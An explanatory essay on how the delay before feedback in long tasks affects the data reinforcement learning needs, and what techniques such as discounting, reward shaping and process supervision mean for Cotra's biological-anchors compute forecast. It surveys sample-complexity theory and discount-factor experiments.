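# Techniques that shorten the feedback horizon of long tasks, and what they mean for AI compute forecasts

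## Why long tasks cost more to learn, and how forecasts count the cost

The feedback horizon of a task is how long a learner must act before it gets a signal about whether an action was good. The horizon is one word for a program that predicts the next word of a text, but it might be several years for a program that runs a company. With a long horizon, a learner needs a great deal of experience for each piece of information about its own actions, and a computer program uses computing power to get that experience. Machine-learning researchers have several techniques for supplying information earlier, and how much data these save matters for forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) bases its forecast on the computing power that training would need. Its median requirement is about ten million times higher under the longest assumption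 about feedback than under the shortest.

### A project with one grade at the end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Suppose such a program spends a hundred hours writing accounting software and makes one edit a minute, 6,000 in all. It gets no feedback until the end, when an examiner tries the software out and awards 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

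The state is everything that bears on the next decision: the code as it stands, the program's notes, the last error message. An action is one edit. The reward is the number that follows each action, which here is 0 after every edit except possibly the last. One complete attempt, from empty folder to verdict, is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards after a given moment, usually with a discount on the later ones:

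G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 1, every edit in a successful attempt has a return of 1. If γ is 0.999, the last edit has a return of 1 but the first has a return of about 0.0025, because the verdict comes 6,000 steps later.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of every possible action in each state. In current systems it is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The value function is a learned prediction of the return from a given state. Fifty hours into the task, its value might be 0.7 if the code is tidy and already does half the job, or 0.1 if the files are disorganized and half-finished.

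A common way to improve a policy is the policy gradient. The program runs a batch of episodes and then adjusts its parameters a little for every action it took:

change in parameters ∝ (return − predicted return) × (direction that makes the action more probable)

Training makes an action more probable if the result that followed was better than the value function predicted, and less probable if it was worse. Averaged over enough episodes, these changes improve performance. The number of episodes needed depends heavily on when the reward comes.

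### What a late verdict does to the data

The accounting program gets one verdict per hundred hours of work. If an examiner marked every edit, the program would get 6,000 verdicts in the same time.

The single verdict also doesn't show which edits were good and which were bad. Suppose edit 212 puts a rounding error into the tax calculation and the examiner misses it. The attempt passes, and the policy gradient makes all 6,000 edits more probable, including edit 212. When an attempt fails, the good edits become less probable along with the bad ones. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward, and the plain policy gradient solves it only by averaging over many attempts. Rounding errors turn up somewhat more often in failures than in successes, and with enough attempts the difference eventually shows.

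A simplified case puts a number on "eventually". Let the final score be the sum of 6,000 contributions, one from each edit, all independent and all equally variable. The variance of the sum is then 6,000 times the variance of a single contribution. The number of samples that it takes to measure an effect of fixed size grows in proportion to the variance, so a program that sees only the total needs 6,000 times as many attempts as one that sees each contribution separately. (That factor already includes the scarcity of verdicts. Scarcity and blur are two descriptions of the same shortage here, and it would be a mistake to multiply them.)

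Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, derived a similar result for the policy gradient itself. They assumed that each moment is independent of the one before, and that the algorithm credits an action with the rewards of roughly the next h steps. The variance of the gradient is then the sum of a term that depends on the task but not on h, and a term from imperfect credit assignment that is proportional to h + 1/h − 2. That expression is zero when h is 1 and close to h when h is large. The data needed should therefore be a constant plus a term proportional to h, and their measurements on a toy image-labelling task fell close to such a line.

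Real projects are worse than this in at least two ways. Edits depend on one another, so their contributions don't simply add. And a program that has never produced working software receives only zero rewards. Once the value function also predicts zero, the policy gradient is zero and the program learns nothing, however long it trains. Hilton and colleagues left this exploration problem out of their analysis.

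### Cotra's formula

Cotra wrote her report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to estimate when somebody could afford to train transformative AI (the "TAI" of the title), which she defines as AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She calculates the cost of training as

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of experience that corresponds to one second of human experience. People read three or four words a second, so for a language model a subjective second is three or four words of text, however fast the hardware processes them. Epoch AI, a research institute, quotes this example from the report in its 2022 visual guide. P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that describe how the need for data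 grows with model size, and training takes K × P^α data points. H, the effective horizon length, is the number of subjective seconds in one data point.

H is the only term that accounts for feedback. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Cotra explained H in terms of what counts as a data point. A data point might be a single word, if the model gets immediate feedback on how well it predicted that word. It might be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour spent on a mathematics problem before looking up the answer. At the longest, it might be an animal's whole life, where the feedback is whether the animal left offspring.

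Cotra's formal definition is more abstract. H is the average amount of data a model must process before one can tell, with a given confidence, whether a small change to the model (a perturbation) improved or worsened its performance. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* reproduces this definition and Cotra's list of factors that make H vary: how rare the true signals are, how noisy or biased their substitutes are, how long an action's consequences take to play out, how much chance affects those consequences, and whether some rare kinds of input matter a great deal.

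Some readers of the draft found the units of H confusing. H is defined as an amount of data, but the report gives it in subjective seconds, and in the formula it must be in subjective seconds *per data point* for the units to cancel and leave FLOP. The three can be reconciled if one converts data into time at the human pace and treats "enough experience to judge one small change" as a single data point.

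The definition still poses a difficulty because it also counts noise. A single pass or fail for the accounting software would seldom show whether a small change to the policy had helped, so on a strict reading H would be many times the hundred hours. In the interview with Filan, Cotra preferred to treat noise and waiting separately. If a coin flip hides half the labels in an image-recognition task, the model needs more images but can process them in parallel. If the model has to do five things in sequence before anyone can judge the result, more parallel data does not remove the wait; only an earlier substitute reward does. She was willing to assume that existing tasks already contain typical amounts of noise, but not typical waits, since researchers keep moving to tasks with longer ones. Her values for H therefore look much more like waiting times than like the full statistical quantity.

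H is a plain multiplier, so doubling it doubles the compute estimate. This is plausible in simple cases. If a blank screen is added between every two frames of a video game, a learner should need about twice the computation to master it. The toy result of Hilton and colleagues also supports proportionality, but only for long horizons, where the constant part of the data requirement is relatively small. They thought it unclear whether realistic tasks ever have horizons that long.

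### A worked example

Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People need some hours to get good at a new game, so she set H at one subjective hour, or 3,600 seconds. For the size of the model she chose something bigger than the brain of a bee and smaller than that of a mouse: F = 1e11 (a 1 with eleven zeros) and P = 3e9. Her constants were K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. Step by step:

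- P^α = (3e9)^0.8 ≈ 3.8e7
- K × P^α ≈ 6.5e10 data points
- times H ≈ 2.3e14 subjective seconds, or some seven million years of play
- times F ≈ 2.3e25 FLOP

At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar this comes to about $200 million. (The line printed in the report has 1e11 inside the power where P should be. That would give about 4e26, so her stated result of 2e25 requires 3e9.)

Now suppose the play can be judged every 36 seconds instead of every hour. If nothing else in the formula changes, the compute needed falls by a factor of 100, to 2.3e23 FLOP, or roughly $2 million. Every technique for earlier feedback aims at this kind of saving, but getting all of it requires feedback after 36 seconds to be as good a guide as feedback after an hour. If the early signal is noisy, averaging out the noise will use up some of the saving. If it is biased, the model may become very good at the wrong thing,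 and more data will not correct that.

For a transformative model, Cotra used far larger numbers, centring her estimates on F = 1e16, ten times her figure for the human brain, and P = 3e14. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought that anything from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible. Her case for a long H was that a transformative model would probably have to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do, and natural selection seems to have produced that ability over generations that lasted months or years. Telling which of two similar models is the better learner might then take a comparable stretch of experience. She also gave several reasons why H might be much shorter, including that human feedback or demonstrations could stand in for long-term results. She divided the possible values of H "somewhat arbitrarily" into three ranges.

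| Range | H, in subjective time | Median H | Median training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | about 1e31 |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | about 3e34 |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | about 1e38 |

Within each range, her distribution is log-uniform, so every tenfold step is equally likely. The median H is about a million times larger in the long range than in the short one, which accounts for six of the seven orders of magnitude between their training compute requirements.

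The lower bound of the long range in the table is corrected from the report's 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake. A log-uniform range from 8.8 hours to 32 years would have a median of about two months, not a year, and Cotra describes all three ranges as equally wide on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI also starts the long range at 1e6 seconds, or 12 days. Its guide lists somewhat different medians (1e32, 3e34 and 1e37 FLOP), so these figures are not reliable to within a factor of ten.

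The overall forecast put transformative AI at around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander judged this about twenty years too late. He attributed most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress rather than to the choice among horizons.

### Three quantities called a horizon

The literature uses "horizon" to mean at least three things, and arguments about compute go wrong when they use a number for one of them as if it were a number for another.

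The length of the task is the simplest. The accounting project takes a hundred hours, however the program learns it.

The discount horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the algorithm counts appreciably. The engineer sets it by choosing γ, and it is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With γ = 0.999 and an edit every minute, that is 1,000 edits, or about 17 hours, so the verdict barely affects anything the program did in the first three days. Cotra told Filan that agents for Atari games in 2015 had discount horizons of about 7 seconds, and that agents for the strategy games Dota 2 and StarCraft in 2020 had reached 5 to 10 minutes. (Her own report has about 2 minutes for Dota 2, against some 20 minutes for a whole game.)

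H depends on the task, the feedback and the training method together, so neither the task's length nor the discount factor γ determines it alone. If the accounting program gets a reliable set of automatic tests that run every ten minutes, the task still takes a hundred hours and γ can stay the same, but H may fall from a hundred hours to nearer ten minutes. Hilton and colleagues suggest that γ sets only an upper limit on the horizon that matters for data, so a long discount horizon need not mean a large H. They speculate that the horizon that matters depends on how long rewards lag behind the particular actions the agent is learning at the time. This lag may grow during training, as the agent masters skills with quick feedback and moves on to those with slow feedback.

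In the charts of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, "time horizon" means the length of task, in human working time, that a finished model completes at a given success rate. As the AI Futures Project notes, this differs from Cotra's H, which describes what training requires rather than what the trained model can do.

### Ways to get a signal sooner

Discounting shortens the wait by giving little or no weight to rewards beyond a certain distance in the future, but the algorithm may then miss actions that only help later. Bootstrapping trains a prediction on a later prediction instead of the final outcome, so if the value function falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after a bad edit, the algorithm can learn from that drop immediately. In reward shaping, the engineer adds small rewards along the way, such as one for every test the accounting software passes. In process supervision,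 now mostly used for language models, a person or another model grades each step of an attempt, whereas outcome supervision grades only the result. Hierarchical methods split the project into subtasks, such as the ledger, the tax rules and the printed reports, each with its own endpoint. With a learned world model, the program trains in a simulation built from earlier experience, which replaces some of the hundred-hour attempts. Human data lets the program start by imitating accounting software that already works, so it does many things right before trial and error begins.

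## Theory of how the data needed grows with the length of a task

Theorists ask how many attempts a learner needs before it acts almost as well as possible, and how that number changes as the attempts get longer. Depending on the assumptions, the number may stay the same or double with every extra step.

The standard setting is an episodic problem with S states, A actions and H steps. The learner starts each episode afresh and takes H actions, seeing a new state and a reward after each one. At first, it does not know the probabilities with which an action in one state leads to another. H is the number of steps, not Cotra's effective horizon length.

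A policy is ε-optimal if its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs to find such a policy with high probability.

### Counting in episodes

*Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Dann and Brunskill, 2015) gave the first lower bound for this setting. Each step could give a reward between 0 and 1. Ignoring logarithmic factors, any algorithm has, in the worst case, at least about S × A × H²/ε² episodes in which its policy is still more than ε worse than the best one, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps per episode. The paper's algorithm has at most S times that many. On the face of it, a task ten times as long takes a hundred times as many episodes.

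Much of that growth comes from measuring the error ε in units of reward, because the maximum total reward also grows with the number of steps, H. If each step can give a reward of up to 1, an error of 1% of the maximum total is ε = 1 for 100 steps and ε = 10 for 1,000 steps, so H²/ε² is 10,000 in both cases. If the total reward is capped at 1 whatever the length, the lower bound becomes S × A/ε², which does not depend on H.

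Even on this scale, the algorithms known at the time needed more episodes for longer tasks. In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal presented an open problem at a learning-theory conference, asking whether this was unavoidable. They conjectured that the number of episodes must grow at least in proportion to H. They also argued for capping only the total reward, whereas earlier work had usually capped the reward at 1/H per step. Capping only the total allows the whole reward to arrive in a single step, as it does when an examiner passes the accounting software.

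*Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2020) refuted the conjecture. In its bound, the number of episodes grows only with about the cube of the logarithm of H. That factor grows about eightfold when H goes from a thousand to a million.

The proof has two parts. First, Wang and colleagues construct a finite list of policies that contains a near-optimal one whatever the environment's rules are. The list is enormous, but the number of episodes needed to evaluate every policy on it grows only with the logarithm of its length. Second, the learner evaluates most policies without running them. It stores the result of each action it tries in each state, and combines these results into synthetic episodes for those policies. It returns to the real environment only when the stored results are likely to run out.

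This works because a long episode is also a large sample. With ten states and 1,000 steps, an episode visits each state a hundred times on average. This holds only if the rules are the same at every step. Otherwise, the learner would have to learn H sets of rules with only one observation of each per episode.

Zhang, Ji and Du then brought the bound close to the lower limit, according to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021). That paper's own bound doesn't depend on H at all, even logarithmically, but it contains S × A raised to a power proportional to S, so it grows very quickly as S increases.

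The last column of the table shows how much these bounds differ on a tiny problem with ten states, two actions and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The figure for Li and colleagues' bound also relies on the assumption that the exponent is exactly S.

| Result | Episodes, total reward capped at 1 | Growth with H | Tiny problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound (Dann and Brunskill, rescaled) | SA/ε² | none | 2,000 |
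| Wang and colleagues | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 1.6 billion |
| Zhang, Ji and Du | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 4,000 |
| Li and colleagues | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none | about 1e18 |

Li and colleagues showed that, with S, A and ε fixed, the number of episodes need not depend on H at all. This matters mainly in theory, because in practice a few factors of log H add far fewer episodes than the 1e18 in the last row.

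### Counting in experience

Such results, which theorists call "horizon-free", assume a cap on total reward and count data in episodes rather than steps. A forecaster could easily misread the term to mean that long tasks need no more data than short ones.

With the cap, accuracy is measured relative to the best possible total. A learner within one per cent of that total may lose ten times as much in absolute terms on a task ten times as long. If the loss has to stay fixed in absolute terms, say at a certain number of dollars per project, the data needed again grows with H², as in Dann and Brunskill's result.

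Even if the number of episodes needed stays the same as tasks get longer, the total amount of experience grows because each episode is longer. Suppose 4,000 episodes are enough for a task of any length. The accounting program then processes 400,000 hours of experience if each project takes a hundred hours, and four million if each takes a thousand. A better algorithm can't remove this growth in the worst case because, as Li and colleagues note, any algorithm needs a number of steps at least proportional to H.

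Cotra's formula already has this form, since the number of data points does not depend on the feedback horizon but the amount of experience in each one does. The horizon-free theorems are evidence against a more pessimistic formula, in which longer tasks need both more data points and more experience in each, and therefore don't justify dropping her multiplier.

The bounds contain no H, but they are independent of task length only if S, the number of states, stays fixed as H grows. In the accounting project, every distinct version of the code is a state, and a longer project has vastly more of them, so the bounds still grow with the length of the task.

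### Twenty choices in a row

In a simple example, an agent moves through a corridor with 20 junctions. At each junction, one turn leads onward and the other leads to a dead end, where the agent waits until the episode ends. The only reward is at the far end, so the agent learns nothing until it first gets there. If it turns at random, it has a 1 in 2^20 chance of getting there in each episode, so its first success takes about a million episodes on average, or some 20 million steps. With 30 junctions, it takes about a billion episodes.

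Directed exploration avoids this. The agent records what it has tried, treats every untried action as if it might lead to the best possible reward, and heads for the nearest untried action. It therefore enters each dead end at most once and reaches the far end within 21 episodes. R-MAX, an algorithm of this kind, needs at most about S × A × H steps in a deterministic environment, or about 800 for the corridor.

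The record helps only if the agent can tell where it is. If the corridor is replaced with a combination lock that takes 20 binary digits and gives no feedback until the last, the agent's state becomes the string of digits it has entered. There are over a million complete strings, and a failed attempt rules out only the string tried. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that for any algorithm there is a deterministic environment of this sort in which it needs about (H × A^H)/2 steps to have even a 50% chance of finding the best policy, where H is the length of the task in steps and A is the number of actions available at each step. For 20 binary choices that is about ten million steps, and directed exploration does not reduce it.

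The accounting project falls between the corridor and the lock. Some mistakes are visible right away, as when code fails to compile, but a wrong assumption about how the client's tax year works may go unnoticed until the examiner finds it. Extra tests, partial marks and progress reports are valuable because they reveal more mistakes early, as in the corridor.

### Learning step rewards from totals

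In the results so far, the learner sees each reward as it earns it. With outcome supervision, it sees only the total for the whole attempt. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyzes how much more data a learner needs with outcome supervision when it works from a fixed set of recorded attempts (trajectories).

The method is ordinary least squares. The learner has a set of candidate functions, each of which assigns a reward to every action in every state, and it assumes that the true function is among them. It splits the recorded trajectories in half. On the first half, it picks the candidate whose step rewards add up most nearly to the observed totals, much as one could work out a shop's prices from receipts that show only the items and the total. It uses that candidate to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half, and any algorithm that learns from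 step rewards can then be trained on the result.

For any policy, the value that the fitted rewards predict differs from the true value by at most about

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate functions, δ is the permitted probability of failure and C is a coverage coefficient. Total rewards again lie between 0 and 1.

C measures how well the recorded data cover the policies under consideration. It is the largest ratio, across all steps, states and actions, of how often a policy would produce a state-action pair at a given step to how often the data contain that pair at that step. Suppose an agent passes through 20 rooms in a fixed order, each with two doors that both lead to the next room, and the data come from random choices. A policy that always picks the left door does so in each room twice as often as the data do, so C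 is 2. The full sequence of 20 left doors occurs in only about one in a million recorded trajectories, so the ratio for whole sequences is about a million. Earlier analyses often depended on this whole-sequence ratio, which grows exponentially with length, but Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough.

The proof has to rule out errors that cancel. A fitted function might overrate the first half of a trajectory and underrate the second by the same amount, leaving every total correct. But many trajectories pass through the same state, and the state alone determines what can follow, so any first half that ends in that state can be joined to any second half that starts there. If the error varied much between first halves, some combinations would have wrong totals, which would increase the least-squares error. The partial sums must therefore be nearly right, up to a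 constant, at every state that appears often in the data.

Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon". Those factors matter a great deal for forecasts. To guarantee the same error, the number of trajectories n must grow as H³, so a task ten times as long needs a thousand times as many trajectories. Each trajectory is also ten times as long, so the total experience grows ten-thousand-fold. The true need may be much smaller than the guarantee requires, and they leave open whether the factors can be removed. But even the 6,000-fold penalty in the simplified accounting example counts as no difference "up to polynomial factors".

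Coverage is the other weak point. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and its state is the whole text so far. Only one sequence of tokens leads to each state, so the first half of one text can't be recombined with the second half of another. As Jia and colleagues acknowledge, covering individual steps then amounts to covering whole trajectories. The coefficient C can therefore be exponentially large, which makes the guarantee very weak.

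Jia and colleagues also studied step rewards for cases where the learner can restart from the middle of an attempt. The learner finishes the attempt many times from that point under a fixed policy and averages the results. The advantage of an action is the average result after that action minus the average result from the same state before the action is chosen. They proved that advantages work as step rewards whichever fixed policy is used. The advantages along an attempt add up, on average, to the improvement over the fixed policy, so the policy with the highest average total is the best one. Adding up the averages without the subtraction can favour a worse policy, because an early action's average already includes the rewards of later steps, and the later steps' own averages count those rewards again. In one constructed example, the policy that maximises this sum is worse than the best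 policy by at least a third of the full reward scale.

### Exploring with outcomes alone

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that starts with no recorded data and has to find the good states itself. The algorithm fits a value function and a reward function together, favouring the pair that is most optimistic about the starting state while still agreeing with the observed total rewards. It runs the resulting policy for part of an episode, switches to a fixed reference policy for the rest, records the total reward and fits again. The number of episodes it needs is at most about C × d × H³/ε², where d is the number of parameters in the functions and C measures how well the best possible data set could cover every policy at once.

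The joint fit is essential because if the learner first settles on a reward function and then explores based on it, a wrong guess may keep it in a region where no new episode would correct the mistake. In the worst case, it never learns a good policy.

Chen and colleagues also found a problem where seeing the reward for each step exponentially reduces the number of episodes needed, even though an episode has only two steps. The learner knows the rules, and the reward is a fairly simple function with d parameters. About d²/ε² episodes are enough if the learner sees both rewards, but the number grows exponentially with d if it sees only their sum. This difference doesn't come from the length of the task, so a forecast based only on the feedback horizon would miss it. In such a problem, either C is exponentially large or another condition of the upper bound fails.

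### When the signal fades

In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) attributes a different exponential growth in the data needed to what happens between an early step and the final result. On a factory line, for example, a part may leave stage 5 slightly defective, and later stages then polish it, mix it with other lots and sort it into coarse grades. Each stage makes the part harder to distinguish from one that left stage 5 sound. Emadi defines a contraction rate η as the share of the statistical difference that survives one stage, so at most η^k remains after k stages. The number of final results needed to tell whether stage 5 worked properly therefore grows at least as fast as (1/η)^k.

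According to the formula, a million results are enough to judge steps up to about 110 stages from the end if η is 0.9 and the original difference is modest (0.1 on Emadi's scale). If η is 0.7, they are enough only for steps up to 32 stages from the end. Doubling the data adds fewer than seven stages when η is 0.9. Repeating the same attempt from the middle has limited benefit, because the outcomes of the repeats are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, any number of repeats is worth at most ten independent ones. For the data requirement to stay polynomial in the length of the process, the number of intermediate checks must grow almost in proportion to that length.

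Emadi writes that the model falls outside Jia and colleagues' theorem, because its coverage coefficient grows exponentially with length. The decay also depends on steps blurring the differences between states. If every step is deterministic and different states always lead to different successors, η is 1 and there is no decay.

This may not measure how hard learning is, because the blurring that hides an early step also reduces that step's effect on the result. In Emadi's own matching example, the gap in success rates between a good and a bad step shrinks along with the evidence, so a learner that cannot tell whether stage 5 was sound loses little by getting it wrong.

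But this holds only while the later steps stay as they are. Suppose one mistake anywhere ruins the attempt, and each of 100 later steps goes wrong one time in ten. A perfect start then leads to success about once in 38,000 attempts, so it hardly matters and the learner can hardly detect its effect. If the later steps improve until each fails one time in a hundred, the same start leads to success 37 per cent of the time, so it matters much more and its effect is easier to detect. A learner that masters the end of a task first may therefore never need the full exponential amount of data.

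For models that learn from worked examples instead of trial and error, the known gaps in the data needed are smaller and less uniform. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) describes the deterministic case, where a model learns to produce an answer through M intermediate steps. If the examples show the steps, the number needed does not grow with M, but if they show only the answer, it can grow in proportion to M. When the steps involve chance, there is no general rule, and the ratio between the two numbers can be arbitrarily large. In a family of logistic models with d parameters and d² steps, seeing the steps reduces the examples needed from order d² to order d, a saving equal to the square root of the number of steps. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), derives a gap of n/log n for a chain of n steps. That formula gives 6.7 times fewer examples for 20 steps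 and 21.7 times fewer for 100, though these figures are calculated, not measured.

Outcome feedback can also teach a model about steps indirectly. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reads a solution, writes out its thoughts and predicts whether the answer is right. If the prediction is accurate and the result depends closely on whether each step is correct, the thoughts must contain information about this, even though no one graded the steps. The argument is weaker if solutions with bad steps often pass, or if the model can use a shortcut. For example, if failed accounting programs can be recognized by their sloppy formatting, a model can predict the result without checking the tax rules. Experiments with graded reasoning steps can measure how often these problems occur in practice.

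### An effective horizon that one can test

The theorems above describe the worst environment that fits their assumptions. Laidlaw and colleagues instead looked for a property that would predict which ordinary environments a standard algorithm can learn. They assembled 155 deterministic environments, of which 67 were based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the video-game benchmark Procgen, and 33 on small grid worlds. Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. They listed every state and transition in each environment, tens of millions in the largest, which let them calculate the best policy and the theoretical bounds exactly.

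In about two thirds of the environments, an agent can act optimally by always choosing the action that would earn it the most reward on average if all its later actions were random.

The property partly predicts success. Laidlaw and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for up to five million steps in each environment. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of the 104 environments that had the property and in 15 of the 51 that lacked it. Predicting PPO's success from this property alone is right in 75 per cent of environments, against 61 per cent for always predicting success.

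Their effective horizon generalises this idea. Suppose the agent tries every sequence of k actions, then plays on at random m times from the end of each, to see which first action does best. The effective horizon combines k and m into a single number of steps, and the data needed to learn the task grows exponentially with that number. The 20-junction corridor has a long effective horizon. At the first junction, the right turning leads to only one more success per half a million random tries than the wrong one, so m must be huge. With a small reward at every junction, a few tries are enough.

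Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon shares little with Cotra's effective horizon length except the name. Training compute grows in proportion to Cotra's horizon length, while the number of trials grows exponentially with Laidlaw and colleagues' horizon. With two actions per step, raising their horizon from 10 to 20 multiplies the number of trials by about a thousand. Cotra's horizon length also measures experience, while theirs counts steps of lookahead, so a task may last many subjective hours even though each decision needs only a few steps.

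Bounds based on the effective horizon were better than earlier bounds at predicting how much data PPO and DQN (an algorithm that learns the value of each action) needed, on all four measures that Laidlaw and colleagues used. They also predicted when it would help to use shaped rewards or to start from a policy learned from human play. None of the earlier bounds in the comparison could do both, because none depends on both the reward and the starting policy. However, the evidence comes from short, deterministic tasks, and calculating the effective horizon required a complete map of each environment, which no one has for a company or a scientific project.

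### What a forecaster cannot take from a worst-case bound

An upper bound gives an amount of data that is enough, but it can be very loose. For the ten-state problem, Zhang, Ji and Du's bound and that of Li and colleagues are both correct, yet they differ by a factor of more than 1e14, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lower bounds show only that some environment is hard, and the proof usually builds that environment for the purpose. Software projects are learnable because they don't resemble a combination lock with 6,000 digits, which is impossible to learn.

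Many of these theorems also treat every state as unrelated to every other, so learning one tax rule doesn't help the learner with the next. Neural networks do generalise, and one that starts from human text has already been trained on thousands of tax rules before its first attempt at the task. Theorems about function classes account for generalisation through coefficients such as C, but nobody has measured these for the tasks in Cotra's long range.

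*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, points out that the variance of the policy gradient also depends on how the model's actions are correlated and what baseline the algorithm subtracts. So for the algorithms in current use, no multiplier based on length alone holds everywhere. To estimate the saving from earlier feedback, a forecaster needs training runs that vary the delay but keep the task the same.

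## Experiments on ignoring distant rewards

An engineer can shorten the discount horizon by lowering γ. The rule of thumb for the horizon comes from adding up the weights on successive rewards, 1 + γ + γ² + …, which gives 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 the total is 100, the same as if the learner gave full weight to 100 steps and none to the rest. But the weights fade gradually, so a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 per cent.

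### What a low discount factor gets wrong

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait 100 steps for a reward of 10. With γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.95^100, or about 0.06, so the agent takes the 1. With γ = 0.99, the later reward is worth about 3.7, so the agent waits. An agent with γ = 0.95 would take the 1 even with perfect knowledge of the task, so more data won't correct that choice.

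The choice between the earlier and later reward flips at γ ≈ 0.977, where the discount horizon is only 44 steps, so the horizon needn't cover the whole delay if the later reward is large enough. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares three policies in a similar case. Two always reach the right answer, one of them in slightly fewer steps on average, while the third answers sooner but is sometimes wrong. When γ is between a certain threshold and 1, the best discounted policy is the faster of the two accurate ones, so discounting saves steps without reducing accuracy. However, the threshold depends on the rewards that the learner is trying to discover.

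The accounting project has no early reward that competes with the examiner's verdict. But if the program can choose when to submit, a low γ favours quick, sloppy work over slow, careful work.

### Why a short-sighted plan can be the better one

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that when data are scarce, planning with γ = 0.6 can give better results than planning with γ = 0.99, even if the real objective has γ = 0.99. Their agent samples each action n times in each state, estimates where the actions lead, and computes the best policy for that estimated model. The researchers then score the policy in the true environment with the true discount factor, γ_eval.

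The explanation is overfitting. With γ = 0, the agent takes the action with the largest immediate reward, so errors about where actions lead can't affect its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on the estimated model. With S states and A actions, there are at least A^(S−2) such policies when γ is near 1. For ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies, and an agent with few samples will often pick one that looks good by chance.

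With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from planning with γ is at most

R_max × (γ_eval − γ) / ((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R_max/(1 − γ)² × √(log(2SA|Π|/δ) / 2n)

Here R_max is the largest possible reward per step and |Π| is the number of policies that could turn out to be optimal. The expression before the plus sign is the loss from short-sightedness, which no amount of data reduces. The rest is the loss from estimation error, which grows with the planning horizon. If the horizon is ten times longer, keeping that loss constant takes at least 10,000 times as many samples. But the bound is extremely loose. For γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.6, it allows a loss of 97.5 × R_max from short-sightedness alone, while no policy can earn more than 100 × R_max.

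The measured losses were far smaller. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and gave the agent between 5 and 50 trajectories of ten random steps each. The best planning γ averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, so the agent did best by looking two or three steps ahead, although the objective spans about 100 steps. In almost every problem, the best γ rose as the data increased. No fixed γ was best for all amounts of data, but the agent could come close by testing candidate values on held-out data.

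These problems probably make short horizons look better than they are. Every action leads at random to one of five states, so the effects of a choice fade quickly. In real work, a mistake such as a wrong assumption about a client's tax year keeps affecting later steps.

The pattern also appears when the agent has an accurate simulator but too little time to use it fully. In the game RockSample, Jiang and colleagues let a search algorithm simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 continuations before each move. The best search depth was always intermediate, and it increased with the number of simulations. *HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar limit for planning with a learned model. On four control tasks, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, scores on three of the four tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at the usual setting of 6.

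Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what a lower γ does to a learned value function. For bootstrapping algorithms, it has exactly the same effect as keeping γ_eval and adding a penalty of

(γ_eval − γ)/2γ × (predicted value)²

once the rewards and the learning rate have been rescaled. The penalty pulls every prediction toward zero, which limits the damage from predictions that are high by accident. In random 4 × 4 grid worlds, a lower γ helped most when data were few and evenly spread, and when the agent was slow to move around the whole grid. A standard penalty on the size of the parameters worked about as well, with γ left at 0.99. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives another equivalence. Planning with γ = 0.9 instead of 0.99 yields the same policy as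 keeping 0.99 and assuming a 9 per cent chance, at every step, of landing in a random state.

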